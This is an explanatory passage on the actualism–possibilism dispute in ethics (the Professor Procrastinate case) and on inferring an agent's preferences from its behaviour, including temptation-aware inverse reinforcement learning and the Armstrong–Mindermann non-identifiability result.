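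Philosophers have argued over this choice since the 1970s. Their best-known case, Professor Procrastinate, comes from Holly Smith (1978) and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Procrastinate receives an invitation to comment on a graduate student's paper before the student's job talk. If she accepts and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she accepts and never writes them, the student gets no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but she won't if she accepts.

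Possibilists hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than accepting would. The two sides can agree completely about what she can do and what she will do. They disagree about whether a course of action that she could follow but won't should count when she decides.

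#### The argument for counting lapses

Actualists point out that following the possibilist's advice can produce the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts, as possibilists say she should, the student ends up with nothing. The objection gets stronger as the stakes rise, because possibilists give the same advice however terrible the result of accepting would be. Possibilism is also hard to believe when only the agent's own interests matter. The philosopher Christopher Woodard describes a traveller who is afraid of flying. She would benefit most from buying a ticket and flying, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board, so advising her to buy it seems to amount to advising her to waste her money.

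Possibilists reply by separating two kinds of obligation. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and do the review, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't do it. A friend who knows her habits should advise her to decline, but Fred Feldman, a possibilist, argues that the best advice can be false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though it's false that he ought to.

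#### The argument against excusing them

Possibilists object to actualism mainly because it lets people escape obligations by being unreliable. Under actualism, Procrastinate has no duty to help the student, simply because she wouldn't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case. A murderer can refrain from killing anyone today and tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

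Actualists reply that ignoring what people will actually do is worse, since the worst outcome also begins with Procrastinate accepting. They can add that possibilism can also excuse bad character. Suppose Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads moral philosophy tonight, although he could play video games tonight and still donate. Reading and then donating would be as good as playing and then donating. Possibilism therefore permits him to play games, even though he will then keep the money.

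*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's distinction between evaluating an option and selecting which options to compare. They evaluate every option by what would happen if the agent took it. Procrastinate ought to decline when the options are accepting and declining, but she ought to accept and write the review when the options are whole courses of action. In the job example, the agent likewise ought to accept the ambitious job and finish it, which is worth 6, but ought to turn it down when the choice is only whether to accept, because accepting would yield 4.

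Nobody can both decline the review and write it. But in a passage quoted by *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter argue that Procrastinate can still do everything she ought. Her reason for declining is that she wouldn't write the review, and that reason would disappear if she accepted and wrote it. This solution requires rejecting a principle that most people find obvious, that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

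#### Between the two positions

On a third view, securitism, the answer depends on what the agent can ensure now. If the agent choosing between the two jobs can guarantee that it will finish the ambitious one, by firmly resolving to or by signing a contract with a penalty for quitting, that job counts as 6. If it would still quit half the time whatever it resolved today, the job counts as 4. This fits the reason for predicting one's own conduct, which is that an agent can't always settle now what it will do later.

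Timmerman describes another compromise, hybridism, which he defends with Yishai Cohen. It uses more than one kind of "ought". What a person ought to do in the practical sense depends partly on her shortcomings, and may be something wrong that stops her from doing something worse later. The act is still wrong, so her shortcomings don't excuse her.

The measures used here support a similar division. If the agent foresees its lapses and takes the safe job, it earns 5, its value gap is zero and its regret falls from 2 to 1. The agent therefore chooses better by counting its lapses. The remaining regret of 1 is what it loses by being unable to rely on itself. Neither job can remove that loss, which shows up only when the agent's earnings are compared with the possibilist's figure of 6.

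### Inferring goals from behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know what the agent wants, but an observer often has to infer this from the agent's choices. Those choices follow the value the agent plans on, so an observer who assumes that the agent plans accurately can get its goals wrong.

Suppose an observer knows the true odds of the ambitious job, how often the agent quits it (half the time), and how much the agent values quitting (2) and the safe job (5). The observer sees the agent take the ambitious job but doesn't know how much it values success. If success is worth x, the ambitious job earns half of 0.6x plus half of 2 on average. An observer who assumes the agent plans accurately will infer that this average is at least 5, and so that x is at least 13.3. The agent actually values success at 10, so the observer has mistaken the agent's planning errors for a stronger desire.

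Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, often allows for random mistakes but otherwise assumes good planning. However, some mistakes are repeated and don't average out as random ones do, such as smoking every day while wishing to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) therefore includes false beliefs and temptation in its model of the agent, and infers them together with the agent's preferences.

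Their agents discount a reward at delay d by the factor 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how strongly they prefer early rewards. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, because the latter feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, slightly more than the $3.23 that $100 in 30 days feels like. The expected value of action a in state s, seen from a delay of d, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\bigr],$$

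where U is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and a′ the action the agent expects to take there. To predict a′, a naive agent uses a delay of d + 1, while a sophisticated one uses 0, the delay at which it will really choose.

In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6 to her and the café 15, with the shop 3 steps away, the café 5, and k = 1. At the start, the café feels worth 15/6 = 2.5 and doughnuts 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets out for the café. At the shop, doughnuts feel worth 6 and the café, 2 steps further on, feels worth 5. Beth has the same preferences but foresees that she would stop for doughnuts. She takes a 7-step route that avoids the shop, because the café at that distance still feels worth 15/8, or about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for doughnuts.

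A good planner would have little reason to take Alice's route. One who preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch nearer the start, and one who preferred the café would have walked on to it. An observer who knows that Alice is naive and values doughnuts at 6 can infer that she values the café at more than 9, because she set out for it, and at less than 18, because she gave in to the doughnuts.

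Evans and colleagues also gave their program three episodes in which an agent chose the doughnut chain twice and the café once. An observer who counted choices, or used a model that leaves out temptation, would conclude that the agent preferred doughnuts. Their model, which includes temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even, but it rose when they assumed that random mistakes were less likely.

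They then asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The model's inferences are therefore somewhat similar to people's. Because the characters were fictional, the experiment can't show whether such inferences are correct for real people.

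Other explanations can fit the same route. If a noodle shop on Beth's way is closed, she might have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed, and she might have no wish to avoid doughnuts. A few observed choices may leave several combinations of beliefs and preferences about equally likely.

#### Deciding what to assume

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a common framework for methods that infer an agent's parameters from its behaviour. A planner turns a set of parameters, such as a utility function, a discount factor and beliefs about the environment, into behaviour. An inverse planner searches for the parameters that best account for observed behaviour. The researcher fixes some parameters as a standard and learns the others from the data. The framework also separates how an agent forms beliefs from how it acts on them, so it can represent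 someone who acts sensibly on biased beliefs.

An agent's choice can appear to reveal either its beliefs or its desires, depending on which of the two the researcher holds fixed. Suppose an agent chooses the ambitious job over the safe option worth 5, and we assume it plans to finish. If we fix the value it places on success at 10, we can infer that it thinks its chance of success is at least 50%. If we instead fix its belief at the true chance of 60%, we can infer that it values success at 8.3 or more.

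#### The limits of behaviour as evidence

More data would help with some of these ambiguities, but no amount can settle them all, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every state. The observer must still split this policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases.

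They show that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is compatible with any goals at all. Three simple explanations always work:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and fails perfectly.

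The person's regret is zero under the second explanation and as large as possible at every step under the third, so an observer can't infer regret from behaviour without first assuming something about goals or planning. The economics paper *Dynamic programming and behavioral rules* contains a related result, that any rule of behaviour solves infinitely many decision problems if the decision-maker may optimise approximately.

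Preferring the simplest explanation does not reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any explanation has to produce the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that policy. The three explanations above add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. Adding a short instruction to reverse both the reward and the planner also turns any sensible explanation into one that is about as simple but says the person wants the opposite.

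Their mathematics depends on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the three simple ones. A sensible explanation of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

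People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and think that with a few of them, the rest might be learned from data. Evans and colleagues make such assumptions when they suppose that the planner goes wrong only through false beliefs, temptation and random mistakes, which rules out an agent who hates everything she does.

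Another reply would use bounded optimality, the assumption that people make good use of limited computing power. Many biases might then be sensible in the environments where humans evolved, which would narrow down the possible planners. This approach also assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false. They also consider the approach extremely difficult to carry out.

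An observer can also ask people what they want and what they expect. If the agent with the two jobs says beforehand that it expects to earn 9 and will certainly finish, the observer no longer has reason to infer from its choice that it values success at 13.3. The agent's answer is also behaviour, and some planner could produce it whatever the agent wanted. Taking the answer as sincere is therefore a normative assumption too, but the assumption is easy to see, and others can dispute it in a particular case.
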